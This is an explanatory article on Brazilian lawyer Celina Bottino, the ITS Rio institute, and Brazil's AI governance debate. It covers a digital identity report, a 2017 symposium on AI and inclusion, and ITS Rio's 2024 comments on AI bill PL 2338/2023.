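# Celina Bottino on AI, human rights and technology governance in Brazil

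## Celina Bottino's career and public work

Celina Bottino is a Brazilian lawyer who works on human rights and technology. She is project director at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that researches digital technology and the law and policy around it. The institute takes part in Brazilian debates on privacy, internet governance and artificial intelligence. In 2024, it proposed changes to the country's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in a technical note.

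Bottino came to technology governance from human rights law. According to her fullest biography, on the website of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, she has a law degree from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) and a master's in human rights from Harvard. She was a researcher in New York at Human Rights Watch, which documents abuses and uses the findings to press governments. At FGV Rio, part of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, she supervised the human rights clinic, a type of law school programme in which students do real legal or research work guided by a lawyer. She also consulted for Harvard's human rights clinic and did research at ISER, a civil society organisation in Rio. The biography gives no dates for these posts, so their order and length are uncertain. It also lists work on children's rights, including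 a directorship at the Darcy Vargas Foundation, which runs a school for more than 150 children. A nearly identical biography from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a network that promotes cooperatively owned online platforms, adds an affiliation with the Berkman Klein Center.

Celina Bottino should not be confused with Thiago Bottino, a law professor at FGV. She may well be the Brazilian lawyer described in CopyrightX's short biography *Celina Beatriz Mendes de Almeida* (2013), who was then a project lead at ITS Rio, had graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 with a focus on international human rights, and had held a fellowship at Human Rights Watch. These details closely match Bottino's, but neither that page nor Bottino's biographies give both names, so work under the longer name should not be attributed to her until a document links the two names.

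### The institute and her post in it

The Datasphere Initiative describes ITS Rio's mission as helping Brazil and the Global South respond well to digital technology, and spreading its benefits widely. The Global South comprises the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which mostly use AI systems designed elsewhere. *Institute of Technology and Society of Rio*, a profile on Devex, a news site for the development sector, describes a team of professors and researchers from Rio de Janeiro State University, PUC-Rio, FGV and other institutions, working in partnership with companies, government agencies and civil society.

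Fabro Steibel, who has a doctorate in communications from the University of Leeds, is the executive director, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel*. Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, is also a director. According to the World Economic Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza*, he is on the executive committee of a global network of more than 100 internet research centres, whose projects include one on AI and inclusion.

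At least some of the institute's funding is for specific projects. Omidyar Network, the investment and philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for the institute's research on digital identity. Biometric Update's *Three emerging market think tanks to collaborate on Good ID recommendations* reported that Omidyar Network was also backing centres in India and Kenya, and that all three were to help develop its concept of "Good ID". The funder therefore supplied the concept as well as the grant, which is relevant when interpreting the results.

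Bottino's biographies give her title at ITS Rio, project director, but don't describe what she decides in that role. The digital identity report lists her as an editor, Steibel as one of the expert contributors, and the institute's innovation team as the study's designers. These sources don't show whether she chooses the institute's projects or decides its position on a bill.

The guess matters because the institute has published a lot about AI, and its publications do not all take the same position. ITS Rio's *Human Rights* page lists a project on decision-making algorithms and rights, alongside projects on cryptography and freedom of expression. In 2024 the institute ran a six-month public consultation on AI regulation with the support of Abranet, a Brazilian association of internet companies. ITS Rio's *O que queremos da Inteligência Artificial?* ("What do we want from artificial intelligence?")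 reports the results. More than 1,300 people registered online, and the organisers also drew on workshops and comments the Senate had received on the bill. Of the contributions on the platform, 23% concerned controlling risks, 17% competitiveness and 14% jobs.

The resulting recommendations include audits and ethical frameworks, but also tax incentives, more computing power in Brazil and regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company tests a product under temporary, adapted rules. Participants chose to take part, so the percentages apply to people already interested in the debate. Even they were undecided, as ITS Rio found more questions and neutral information in the contributions than praise or criticism.

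Other AI work came from colleagues and partners. Branco and Teffé (2025) compiled *Inteligência artificial e sociedade conectada*, a 368-page collection by various authors in a series from the institute's postgraduate course in digital law. The institute also worked with CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, to propose a national body for AI safety. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* proposes that the body carry out research and international cooperation under independent governance. The body would be advisory and, according to CEBRI's *Policy Papers* page, should not overlap with existing regulators.

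These publications could support a case for lighter duties on companies or for stricter audits, but neither case would show what Bottino thinks. A sensible rule is to treat a view as hers only if she signed it or a source quotes her by name, and to attribute other work to the institute or colleague that produced it. By that rule, the record on AI is almost entirely institutional. Her clearest credit is for editing a report on a related subject, digital identity, which connects her to the text as a whole but doesn't make her the author of any particular sentence.

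### The 2020 report on digital identity

ITS Rio published the report *Good ID in Latin America* in July 2020. Bottino edited it with Clara Langevin, a graduate consultant from Columbia University. The report defines digital identity as a secure technical way of identifying people remotely, backed by a responsible institution and consistent legislation. Over a year of research, the team reviewed the literature, looked at four sectors (government services, finance, healthcare and social protection) and interviewed people in Mexico, Chile, Peru and Brazil for the case studies.

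The report argues that identity is a legal right in itself, rooted in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a means of access to other rights. It separates this right from any duty to carry identification. Anyone who wants to enrol in the system should be able to, but enrolment need not be compulsory. The report recommends that governments offer vulnerable users a free digital credential and that banks ideally make basic identity checks free. It treats the lack of any way for bank customers to complain, or to see the history of their own data, as a sign of bad practice in such a technically advanced industry. It also says that hospitals should never make urgent care depend on identification.

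Social protection is the hardest of the four, because the people who most need cash transfers or pensions are also the least likely to hold documents. According to the web page for ITS Rio's *Good ID* project, 22% of people in Brazil had no birth registration two decades earlier. Digitisation can make things worse for people without papers, because they then lack the digital credential too. During the pandemic, the project team also studied two apps that the state-owned bank Caixa Econômica Federal had launched for emergency payments to informal workers.

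### A refused benefit as a human rights problem

Taking a human rights approach to a technology means judging it by its effects on legally protected rights and determining who must prevent, explain and repair violations. In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells street food applies for a monthly cash transfer. Software compares her entry in CadÚnico, Brazil's unified registry for social programmes, with employment records. It counts a job she left two years ago, calculates an income above the limit and rejects her application.

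The human rights approach to judging the software starts with the individual applicant. Another approach is to judge it by its average performance. If it wrongly turns away 2% of a million eligible applicants, or 20,000 people, a ministry might still consider it better than its clerks.

The refusal affects several of her rights. Brazil's constitution promises social assistance to those who need it, so the assistance is an entitlement, not a favour. She has a right to know the reason for the refusal and to contest it. The old job record is inaccurate personal data, and the constitution has expressly protected personal data since 2022. If such mistakes are concentrated in one group, such as people with irregular work, they also raise an equality concern, whether or not anyone intended it. Brazilian evidence supports that concern. Research on the national identity system, described in Biometric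 Update's *Tension between Brazil's digital ID system and rules slowing progress*, links racial and gender inequality to the lack of a working digital identity, and so to exclusion from services on gov.br, the federal government's online portal. Ladeira and Amaral take a legal approach to the same problem in *Perspectiva racial na interlocução entre a Declaração sobre Princípios de Direitos Humanos*. They examine how far the Brazilian constitution supports the principles on AI and human rights that Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, issued in 2023, using the protection of Black Brazilians as their test.

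The state has the main duty because it owes her the benefit if she qualifies, and it keeps that duty when it buys the software from a contractor. The ministry should check before launch who is likely to be excluded, keep an alternative available for people who cannot use an app, and give reasons for each refusal. Under the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, the contractor has its own responsibility to avoid harming rights and to help repair any harm it causes. Those principles are not legally binding, so a careful ministry would write the same duties into the contract.

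As a remedy, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law lets her request the correction of wrong data, a review of any decision made by a machine alone, and the criteria behind that decision. If the body responsible withholds the criteria as a trade secret, the national data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the system for discrimination. But the law does not require a human to carry out the review, so a second automated check could repeat the first mistake. And if an official clicked "confirm" on the refusal, the ministry can argue that the machine did not act alone. A full remedy would correct the record, pay her for the missed months, and reopen the files of other people excluded by the same outdated data, since most of them will never complain.

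The Federal Public Defender's Office often brings cases against the federal government for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A research group at the office's school, the Escola Nacional da Defensoria Pública da União, was considering automated decisions before PL 2338/2023 existed. The group's *Nota Técnica n. 1 GPDMHDTIA* set out human rights principles that AI can endanger and proposed legislative measures to the jurists who were examining three earlier AI bills.

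One limit of this approach is that human rights law sets no acceptable error rate for welfare software. Checks against fraud also protect a budget that other poor households depend on, and Brazilian governments regularly argue in court that they must fulfil social rights only as far as the budget allows. A rights lawyer would probably answer that, under the principle of proportionality, the state may check incomes but must use the means that least harm the people it checks. Having staff review only refusals costs far less than having them review every application, and the ministry could keep paying existing recipients during a review. How much delay or fraud to accept in exchange for these protections is still a political choice.

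Of the work that carries Bottino's name, the 2020 report is the one that shows this approach. It is strongest on prevention, as ITS Rio asks governments to assess the whole national identification system, including its legal framework, before they bring biometrics (identification by fingerprint, face or iris) into social protection, and to weigh the risk of exclusion before they connect welfare databases to digital identity schemes. The report covers remedies less fully. It includes complaint and redress among its main recommendations for banks, but the three for social protection contain no appeal procedure, even though a wrong refusal there may leave a family without food.

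One of those three recommendations is a single registry for social protection, which the report recommends because scattered records make poor people harder to reach. But one wrong entry in that registry can affect a person in every programme that relies on it. The recommendation is defensible if corrections reach those programmes as quickly as errors do, and that depends on the kind of appeal the list leaves out.

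Governments in the region do not seem to have followed the advice on prior assessment. In a later regional study that cites the 2020 report, Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, found that all twelve countries it examined were collecting and processing biometric data for digital identification without a prior human rights assessment. The two studies are not wholly independent, because Juan Carlos Lara, then the organisation's director of research and public policy, was an expert contributor to the report Bottino edited.

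## AI and inclusion seen from the Global South

From 8 to 10 November 2017, ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center brought more than 170 people from over 40 countries to the Museum of Tomorrow in Rio de Janeiro to discuss AI and inclusion. They held the symposium on behalf of the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, whose executive committee includes Carlos Affonso Souza. ITS Rio's *Global Symposium* mentions guests from advocacy, philanthropy, media, policy and industry. It lists the funders as the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, the Open Society Foundations and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries.

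The organisers worried that AI was still largely "the province of a few large companies and powerful nations", as they wrote in the Berkman Klein Center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All*. A country that mostly buys its AI has little say over the data a system learns from, the language it handles best or the errors its makers tolerate.

### The questions raised in Rio

The organisers collected research questions from the sessions and group exercises, and published them in the Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018). They sorted the questions into a grid by stage of an AI system's life (design, development, deployment and evaluation) and type of intervention, such as education or policy-making. The cell with the most questions was about definitions at the design stage, which the organisers attributed to the audience's academic leaning.

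Participants asked whether global data mining was a form of digital colonialism, and whether the Global South should build its own infrastructure or rely on what the North had already built. Others asked about people who do not want AI systems to include them. Participants also challenged the symposium's theme, asking whether the focus on inclusion gave people an excuse to ignore inequalities of race, gender and class.

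In response to that criticism, the organisers concluded that "inclusion" can put the burden on excluded communities to fit into a system that others designed. They proposed self-determination as an alternative or amendment, meaning that communities should drive both the discussion and the use of AI. If a city were buying a chatbot for its public clinics, for example, inclusion might mean adding speech from poorer districts to the training data, while self-determination would also give residents a say in whether the clinics need a chatbot.

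The other conclusions were more general. The organisers wanted users to help design tools and produce data, auditors to measure the fairness of algorithms, and researchers to act on urgent problems while studying them. These were proposals that the symposium did not test. The organisers also admitted that institutions in the Global North dominate research even on the Global South. Their own document is an example, since Harvard holds the copyright and they wrote it to inform a Canadian funder's research agenda.

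### What followed, and Bottino's part in it

Bottino's part is clearest in the follow-up, a session on the same subject at the December 2017 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. Bottino and Arun (2017) proposed the session. Chinmayi Arun was then at the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi.

They wrote that actors in the Global North had dominated policy debates about AI, and that the developing world lacked the informed perspectives it needed to take part, even though AI would affect it directly. They divided inclusion into two problems. One was the gap between North and South in developing, designing and applying AI. The other was AI's uneven impact on marginalised groups, including poor and rural people, ethnic minorities, women and people with disabilities. Much of the remaining text, including a passage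 weighing AI's benefits against its risks, repeats ITS Rio's announcement of the symposium almost word for word. The remarks on Northern dominance are therefore better evidence of what Bottino thought, though she wrote them with Arun.

The planned talks also show why "a Global South perspective" cannot mean a single opinion about what to do, even though countries in the Global South share a position in the market and in the debate. Arun was concerned about India, where she thought AI could tip a delicate balance of power towards the state. Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub, a research centre, stressed that Asia is not monolithic, as South Korea, Japan and Singapore are better equipped to deal with AI than poorer economies.

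Souza moderated the session on 18 December and, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion* (2017), argued for continuing the conversation. The official IGF report lists the ownership of AI and the role developing countries might play among the main issues. The proposal had listed Bottino as rapporteur, the person who writes up a session.

In late February 2018, Bottino emailed the network a link to a web page presenting the symposium's results. The message (Bottino, 2018, in *Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs Package*) is signed on behalf of both organising teams, so its opinions are theirs collectively. A reader in Nairobi replied that the material had been very useful at a Kenyan event on AI and inclusion.

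Celina Bottino is almost certainly Celina Beatriz Mendes de Almeida, the ITS Rio project lead in the 2013 CopyrightX biography. The email's sender appears as "Celina Beatriz", and its signature reads "Celina M.A. Bottino".

### Her link to platform cooperativism

A platform cooperative sells goods or services through a website or app that its workers or users own and govern democratically. At the 2017 symposium, someone asked whether such cooperatives could offer an alternative if AI reduced the need for labour and so excluded people from the economy. Five years later, ITS Rio hosted the annual conference of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, again at the Museum of Tomorrow.

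The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Opening Remarks by Celina Bottino* (2022) introduces Bottino as a director of the local host organisation and describes her 15-minute slot as a warm welcome. ITS Rio's programme, *Owning the Future* (2022), also lists her as guiding participants through the schedule and closing the conference with Trebor Scholz, the consortium's founding director. These are a host's duties, and they don't show whether she sees cooperatives as a serious answer to large platforms.

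Besides hosting, her institute, ITS Rio, belonged to the consortium's circle of supporting members, developed a course with it on cooperatives and blockchain-based organisations, and published a study of the Brazilian movement. In that study, *Cooperativismo de Plataforma no Brasil*, Zanatta (2022) distinguished large, established cooperatives, which see platforms as a chance to innovate and enter new markets, from grassroots collectives, which want to improve precarious work. AppJusto, for example, lets couriers set their own delivery prices and doesn't rank them.

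The grassroots projects were small. The Homeless Workers' Movement built a WhatsApp assistant to connect its members with customers. According to the programme, it had been used just over 3,000 times, in a country with about 1.5 million platform drivers and couriers. But Zanatta found that cooperatives were split between innovation and social justice, and Brazilian arguments about AI are split in the same way. Zanatta later co-wrote an argument for putting inequality first, while Ronaldo Lemos, who spoke at the same conference, has argued for building AI.

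### Building a Brazilian AI

Lemos co-founded ITS Rio and is its chief scientist, and João Victor Archegas, a law professor, coordinates work there. Their essay "A IA achada na rua" ("AI found in the street") appeared in Fundação Itaú's *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special magazine issue on AI.

The essay begins with the idea that people find unexpected uses for a technology once they have access to it. This is difficult with AI because a few companies and countries control the data, computing power and models. The essay reports that the United States and China have half of the world's large data centres, and that a company in the Global South may have to spend up to $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model.

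Lemos and Archegas borrow the concept of technodiversity from the philosopher Yuk Hui, who holds that each society develops its own relationship with technology from its history and values. Language models carry assumptions about what it means to reason, understand and speak. If Brazil only imports these models, it also imports their assumptions, along with priorities that may make little sense there.

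They argue that Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, deals almost exclusively with reducing risk, under strong European influence. They compare it to a car with state-of-the-art brakes and no engine. The engine would be access to computing power, open public data, applied research and room to experiment. They point to Japan and Singapore, which allow developers to train AI on copyrighted works, and to the Brazilian state of Goiás, whose law of May 2025 promotes open-source software, local development and AI teaching in schools.

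Brazil does support AI development outside the bill, however. Elsewhere in the same issue, Célia Cruz and Cássio Aoqui note that the federal government's AI plan provides R$23 billion for infrastructure and connectivity up to 2028. With that funding in place, the bill could concentrate on safety. Lemos and Archegas could reply that money alone doesn't change copyright rules or open up public data, and that a later government can drop a spending plan more easily than it can repeal a law. Cruz and Aoqui's finding that the plan lacks clear guidelines for civil society organisations gives them some support. The reply seems right, but it only justifies legislating for innovation, not necessarily doing so in the same bill.

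The foreign examples are less convincing. In Yiwu, a small Chinese city, more than 300 traders reportedly raised profits by 15% after using AI to write scripts and translate product videos. The figure comes from the director of an innovation lab in Shenzhen, and without a comparison group it's unclear whether AI caused the gain. Chinese traders also work in one of the two countries that dominate computing. Singapore's copyright exception covers anyone with lawful access to a work, so a similar Brazilian rule would let a Californian company train AI on Brazilian songs as freely as a start-up in Recife could, and the musicians might get nothing from either. The essay acknowledges this tension with the creative industries in Japan but doesn't resolve it for Brazil.

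### Starting from inequality

A model built in Brazil with Brazilian data, and fluent in Portuguese, could still treat Black Brazilians worse than white ones. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2024), Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta argue that regulation should start with this problem. Their essay uses critical social theory, which studies how power and history shape social institutions, often with the aim of changing them.

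The essay criticises an older bill, 21/2020. The bill began as a set of principles based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a later version in the Chamber of Deputies favoured as little state regulation as possible. The essay first objects that principles without binding duties let companies advertise their ethics without changing what they do. It therefore supports calls for strong obligations, including impact assessments, before a system goes into use.

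The second step concerns what those duties should address. About 5 million enslaved Africans were taken to Brazil, 40% of all those shipped to the Americas. The essay connects that history, and the killing of Indigenous peoples, to racism today. Many Brazilians nevertheless believe their country is a "racial democracy" without racism. The researcher Tarcízio Silva describes a "double opacity", in which people deny both racism and the politics of technology. A regulator who shares those beliefs will treat a discriminatory result as a technical fault, even though the system may have accurately learned an existing social pattern.

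The third step concerns who has the authority to describe the problem. The philosopher Sueli Carneiro uses the word "epistemicide" for the process by which a society stops recognising Black and Indigenous people as producers of knowledge. Figueira and her co-authors therefore draw on thinkers such as the Indigenous leader Ailton Krenak and the Black feminist Lélia Gonzalez to rethink the bill's principles. They also note that in 2022 the Senate set up a commission of 18 jurists to prepare an alternative text, and that none of its members were Black or Indigenous, although its public hearings were more diverse.

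A regulator can use this history to decide where to look and who should carry the burden of proof, but not exactly what to write in a rule. The essay's complaint about the old principles therefore applies to new ones too, even if they are much better. Take the welfare software that wrongly refuses a street vendor. Under a general promise of fairness, the ministry might wait for complaints. If it started from Brazil's history, it would expect errors to fall more heavily on Black applicants with irregular work, test for that before launch, and ask their organisations what counts as harm. But like human rights law, this approach sets no acceptable error rate, so legislators would still have to set thresholds or give a regulator the power to do so.

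Part of the criticism is also out of date, because PL 2338/2023, which grew out of the commission's work, does contain binding duties. The point about who writes the rules still applies.

### How far the two answers conflict

They disagree most about what to do first. Lemos and Archegas fear that Brazil will regulate an industry it doesn't have, while Figueira and colleagues fear that the industry will grow on top of old inequalities. Neither side rejects the other's aim outright. Lemos and Archegas want AI to emerge from public schools, workers' cooperatives and Indigenous peoples, and credit the European model with protecting fundamental rights. In an older article that Figueira and her co-authors quote, Souza, Lemos and Steibel preferred broad principles to rules for each new technology because detailed rules soon become obsolete, but they also saw a need for regulation to preserve fundamental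 rights.

Some critics of the AI industry also want to build alternatives to it. In June 2024, the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights met in Rio with partners, including computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, to discuss alternatives to the dominant systems. Coding Rights' *IA para o bem comum* (2024) recommends decentralised local ecosystems in which people develop technology for their own setting. Lemos and Archegas ask for something similar, but these groups are more suspicious of the industry. The hard cases arise when safeguards conflict with local development, for instance when an impact assessment costs more than a small Brazilian developer can afford but a foreign competitor can easily pay for it.

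Bottino's 2017 proposal with Arun predates both essays and raises the problem each starts from. Lemos and Archegas want to close the gap between North and South by building, while the critical theorists want the law to address the uneven impact on marginalised groups first. Bottino and Arun called these two dimensions "often interrelated, but analytically distinct" and did not rank them. They also wrote that aligning AI with human values would create the trust needed for its widespread use, which suggests they expected adoption and wanted to shape it. The proposal takes no position on copyright exceptions, public computing or duties before launch, so it doesn't show which side she would take.

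## ITS Rio's 2024 proposal for Brazil's AI bill

Bottino and Arun proposed no AI laws in 2017, but by 2024 Brazil's Congress was writing one. On 8 May that year, ITS Rio completed *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), its comments for the office of Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was in charge of the text. The note is unsigned, so its positions are the institute's, and it doesn't show whether Bottino worked on it or agreed with it.

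### The bill's path through Congress

According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill that came out of the jurists' work. Senado Federal records show that a temporary committee then studied it alongside older AI bills. Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and may rewrite it. On 24 April 2024, his office released a substitute text, a full replacement draft, and ITS Rio had two weeks to respond.

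Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reports that the committee had planned to vote before the mid-year recess, but disputes over the text delayed the vote. Gomes presented another version on 28 November. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

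The bill has moved slowly since then. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed to deliver his opinion on 19 May 2026, and the Chamber was to vote eight days later. Neither happened on schedule, which TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he wanted agreement with the Senate before a vote and that Ribeiro was still writing his opinion, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026).

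Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections. By October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still in the Chamber in November, and no vote had been reported by early December 2026.

### Risk categories, rights and a missing regulator

The substitute text followed the European Union's AI Act in setting heavier duties for riskier uses. It banned uses with "excessive" risk, such as autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control, and restricted live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions relevant to policing. It classed other uses as high-risk or placed them in a residual category.

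A system's risk category would affect who paid for harm it caused. The consumer association Idec (2024) quoted the bill's liability article in comments it sent the Senate on the same day as ITS Rio. The supplier or operator of a high-risk system would have to compensate victims even if it had done nothing wrong, a rule called strict liability. For other systems, the law would presume that the company was at fault and let it try to prove otherwise. Idec objected that the strongest rights to transparency and explanation applied only to high-risk systems or those with significant legal effects.

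The substitute left the regulation of high-risk systems to a new national AI system, the SIA, but didn't name the authority in charge. In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA and make the data protection authority, the ANPD, its coordinator. Barbieri Advogados see a constitutional problem in how the Senate's bill assigns regulatory powers. Brazil's constitution generally lets only the president propose laws that give federal agencies new tasks, which probably explains why the government sent its own bill.

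### Consultation, competition and jobs

ITS Rio first wanted more people to discuss the text. The Senate had relied on hearings and written notes, and had given no formal account of which suggestions it accepted or why. Brazil's central bank gives such an account in its consultations. ITS Rio asked for a calendar of sessions with the public and industry, using online civic tools as well as hearings, and cited the public consultations behind Brazil's internet and data protection laws. Idec agreed, and thought the substitute's provisions for public participation risked being a formality because nobody would have to account for what came of that participation.

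The committee did hold more hearings, including one on 1 July about how to classify risk, announced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). But ITS Rio had asked for something broader than hearings. Civil society groups raised the complaint again in the Chamber, using Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* to ask Ribeiro to publish his draft and leave time to study it.

The institute also wanted to rebuild the bill around competitiveness, risk control and innovation. Under competitiveness, it warned that large technology companies were buying or gaining control of newcomers. It drew on the work of the United Kingdom's competition authority, which feared that companies controlling critical inputs for AI models would restrict access to them, that large firms would exploit their market positions, and that partnerships among them would entrench their power. ITS Rio asked for faster antitrust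 procedures and for software to monitor competition in AI markets. It also included employment under competitiveness, proposing to retrain workers through Brazil's existing training and research bodies.

This part of the note would give the state more to do, which is evidence against reading the note as a plea for deregulation. But ITS Rio, citing the short deadline, offered specific wording only on sandboxes and research, not on competition or jobs. It also overstated its case when it called the substitute almost silent on promoting innovation and said employment was nearly absent from it. Idec, which was generally critical of the same text, listed innovation, worker protection and training among the areas where the text had improved.

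Congress has since taken up competition separately. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill that creates a digital markets unit in Cade, the antitrust authority, and lets Cade impose special obligations on large companies. The bill now goes to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Innovation has also had its own bill, a tax regime for data centres that would reduce revenue by an estimated R$7.2 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Prado (2026) in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*. The federal government proposed both bills, and nothing links either to ITS Rio's note, but they weaken the argument that the AI bill has to cover all three subjects.

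### Grading risk on evidence

ITS Rio's most radical proposal was to abandon risk tiers fixed in advance. Authorities would instead examine how each sector uses AI at predictable intervals, gather evidence, grade the uses by risk and set duties to match. ITS Rio argued that legislators should estimate how likely and how serious the harm is before labeling a use high-risk, and it saw no sign that they had. A list of high-risk uses written too early could leave some groups unprotected and impose duties for harms that never occur.

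ITS Rio also found the risk tiers confusing, because the text classified a system by its characteristics, its area of use and its place in the supply chain, and these could point to different levels of risk. It cited a ruling by the federal audit court, the TCU, which had warned that the two main AI bills might endanger innovation and had suggested a more flexible method like the British one.

ITS Rio's complaint about the residual category is harder to assess. It wrote in the note that even these lower-risk uses carried more than 20 obligations, but it didn't list them or cite the articles. The number is also a poor measure of the burden, because telling customers they are talking to a machine may take one line of text, while an impact assessment can take months. Idec thought the same category had too few protections. Both complaints could be fair if the bill imposed many small duties and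 few that would help an injured person.

ITS Rio misstated the note's main cost figure when it wrote that, according to the EU's impact assessment, high-risk AI uses consume 4–5% of available investment. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the rules would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding another 2–5%. A company that spends R$1 million on a high-risk system might therefore pay up to R$50,000 to comply and up to another R$50,000 for verification. Neither cost would apply to a company with only low-risk products.

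ITS Rio used the European figure to argue that small companies would sell themselves to larger ones that could spread the cost. But the figure is a percentage of investment, so it implies the same proportional burden for large and small firms. The argument works only if much of the cost is fixed, like a legal opinion that costs the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't show how much of the cost is fixed.

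While the bill has waited in the Chamber, Brazil has partly tried regulation by sector. TozziniFreire describes a Federal Council of Medicine resolution that gives doctors the final say over diagnoses and forbids AI systems to communicate them directly to patients. The telecoms regulator, Anatel, adopted eight binding but broad principles for AI, including non-discrimination and transparency. The securities regulator has so far created a division whose work includes guidelines on advanced computing. Regulators can evidently act without a general AI law, but the protection they provide varies widely, and a sector without a strong regulator might get none.

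### Sandboxes and research

Article 46 of the substitute said authorities "may" authorise a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial). ITS Rio proposed that they "must" promote sandboxes, and that the competent authority must fund and staff at least one. Small companies and start-ups that met the entry conditions would have priority. The EU's AI Act also requires sandboxes and generally makes them free for small firms. ITS Rio quoted the rule on free access, but its own draft articles offer priority and unspecified incentives instead.

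The note acknowledges that limited budgets and time make sandboxes selective, which is their main weakness and one the OECD had already pointed out. The ANPD set up its AI sandbox without waiting for the bill. It has three companies, one working on the security of AI agents, one on railway management and one on medical AI. The first cycle began in March 2026 and mostly involved setting up the tests and identifying obstacles. According to TozziniFreire, the findings included a need for better communication between the companies and a University of São Paulo research centre. Such findings are useful to a regulator, but a sandbox this small can't do much about market concentration. A rule giving small firms priority would help them compete for places, but it wouldn't create more places.

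The request on research is less convincing. The substitute exempted testing, development and research if the results were not put on the market. ITS Rio called this distinction arbitrary and wanted the exemption to cover research that does reach the market, if its purpose remains exclusively scientific. It argued that the European law was more generous. But the European article it quoted covers systems "put into service" solely for scientific research, which in EU law is a different act from placing them on the market. Another paragraph of the same article exempts research before a system reaches the market, much as the Brazilian text did.

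The proposed wording is also flawed because it deletes the word "not" from the phrase about the market. Read literally, it would exempt research that is on the market but not work that never leaves the laboratory. ITS Rio surely didn't intend that, and a better draft could cover both.

### A CV-screening tool under each design

In a hypothetical case, a start-up with eight employees sells supermarkets a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. The tool was trained on past hiring decisions, in which managers had mostly chosen people who lived near their stores, so it gives lower scores to applicants from distant postcodes. As a result, a qualified woman from the outskirts never gets an interview.

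Under the substitute text, the start-up's duties would depend on how the SIA classified the tool. The original 2023 bill had named recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company would be wise to plan for that classification by assessing the tool's effects on applicants' rights, arranging human supervision and preparing to explain a ranking. If the tool were classified as high-risk and harmed the applicant unlawfully, she would not have to prove that the start-up was careless. If it fell into the residual category, the start-up could defend itself by proving that it was not at fault. In both cases, she would first have to find out that software had ranked her and that her postcode had counted against her.

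Under ITS Rio's design, the start-up's recruitment software would not be classed as high-risk when the law took effect, but the start-up would still have to obey data protection and anti-discrimination law. An authority would review recruitment software at set intervals and impose heavier duties if it found evidence of harm. Meanwhile, the start-up could apply for priority access to a sandbox, where it could run the same CVs with and without postcodes and see which candidates dropped off the shortlist before a national chain used the tool on thousands of people. The research exemption would not apply, because software sold to supermarkets doesn't have an exclusively scientific purpose.

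ITS Rio's design would cost the start-up less and could produce a better rule, because the authority would know what these tools do. But recruitment has no dedicated regulator comparable to Anatel. The labour ministry and labour prosecutors could take on the work, though they would need to be given the task and the technical staff. The start-up and its customers also hold most of the evidence. Rejected applicants can't compare their scores, so few will complain, and an authority that waits for complaints may conclude that the risk is low.

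### The case for duties fixed in advance

Idec based its argument on this imbalance of information. Victims usually can't see how a system works, and faults can come from the data, from poor security or from what the system learned. Idec therefore wanted strict liability for all AI, shared by everyone in the supply chain. It also wanted the people affected to receive information and explanations, whatever the level of risk. It thought a weaker liability rule would also give companies less reason to check their products.

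The consumer group Idec wanted credit scoring on the high-risk list and had evidence of discrimination in it. It reported that the credit bureau Serasa Experian's algorithms used the first three digits of people's postcodes, and that these had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived. A rule that mentions only race would not cover this. Idec therefore asked the Senate to restore an article from the earlier bill that prohibited discrimination even through apparently neutral criteria. That article would directly help the applicant from the outskirts.

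Nine months before ITS Rio's note, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of Brazilian digital rights groups, made a related argument about the original bill in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023). The coalition argued that transparency and diversity must begin when developers conceive and design a system, or the system may perpetuate structural discrimination. On that view, a review after launch comes too late for the first people the system harms. The coalition also thought regulation could support innovation, so it rejected a simple choice between the two.

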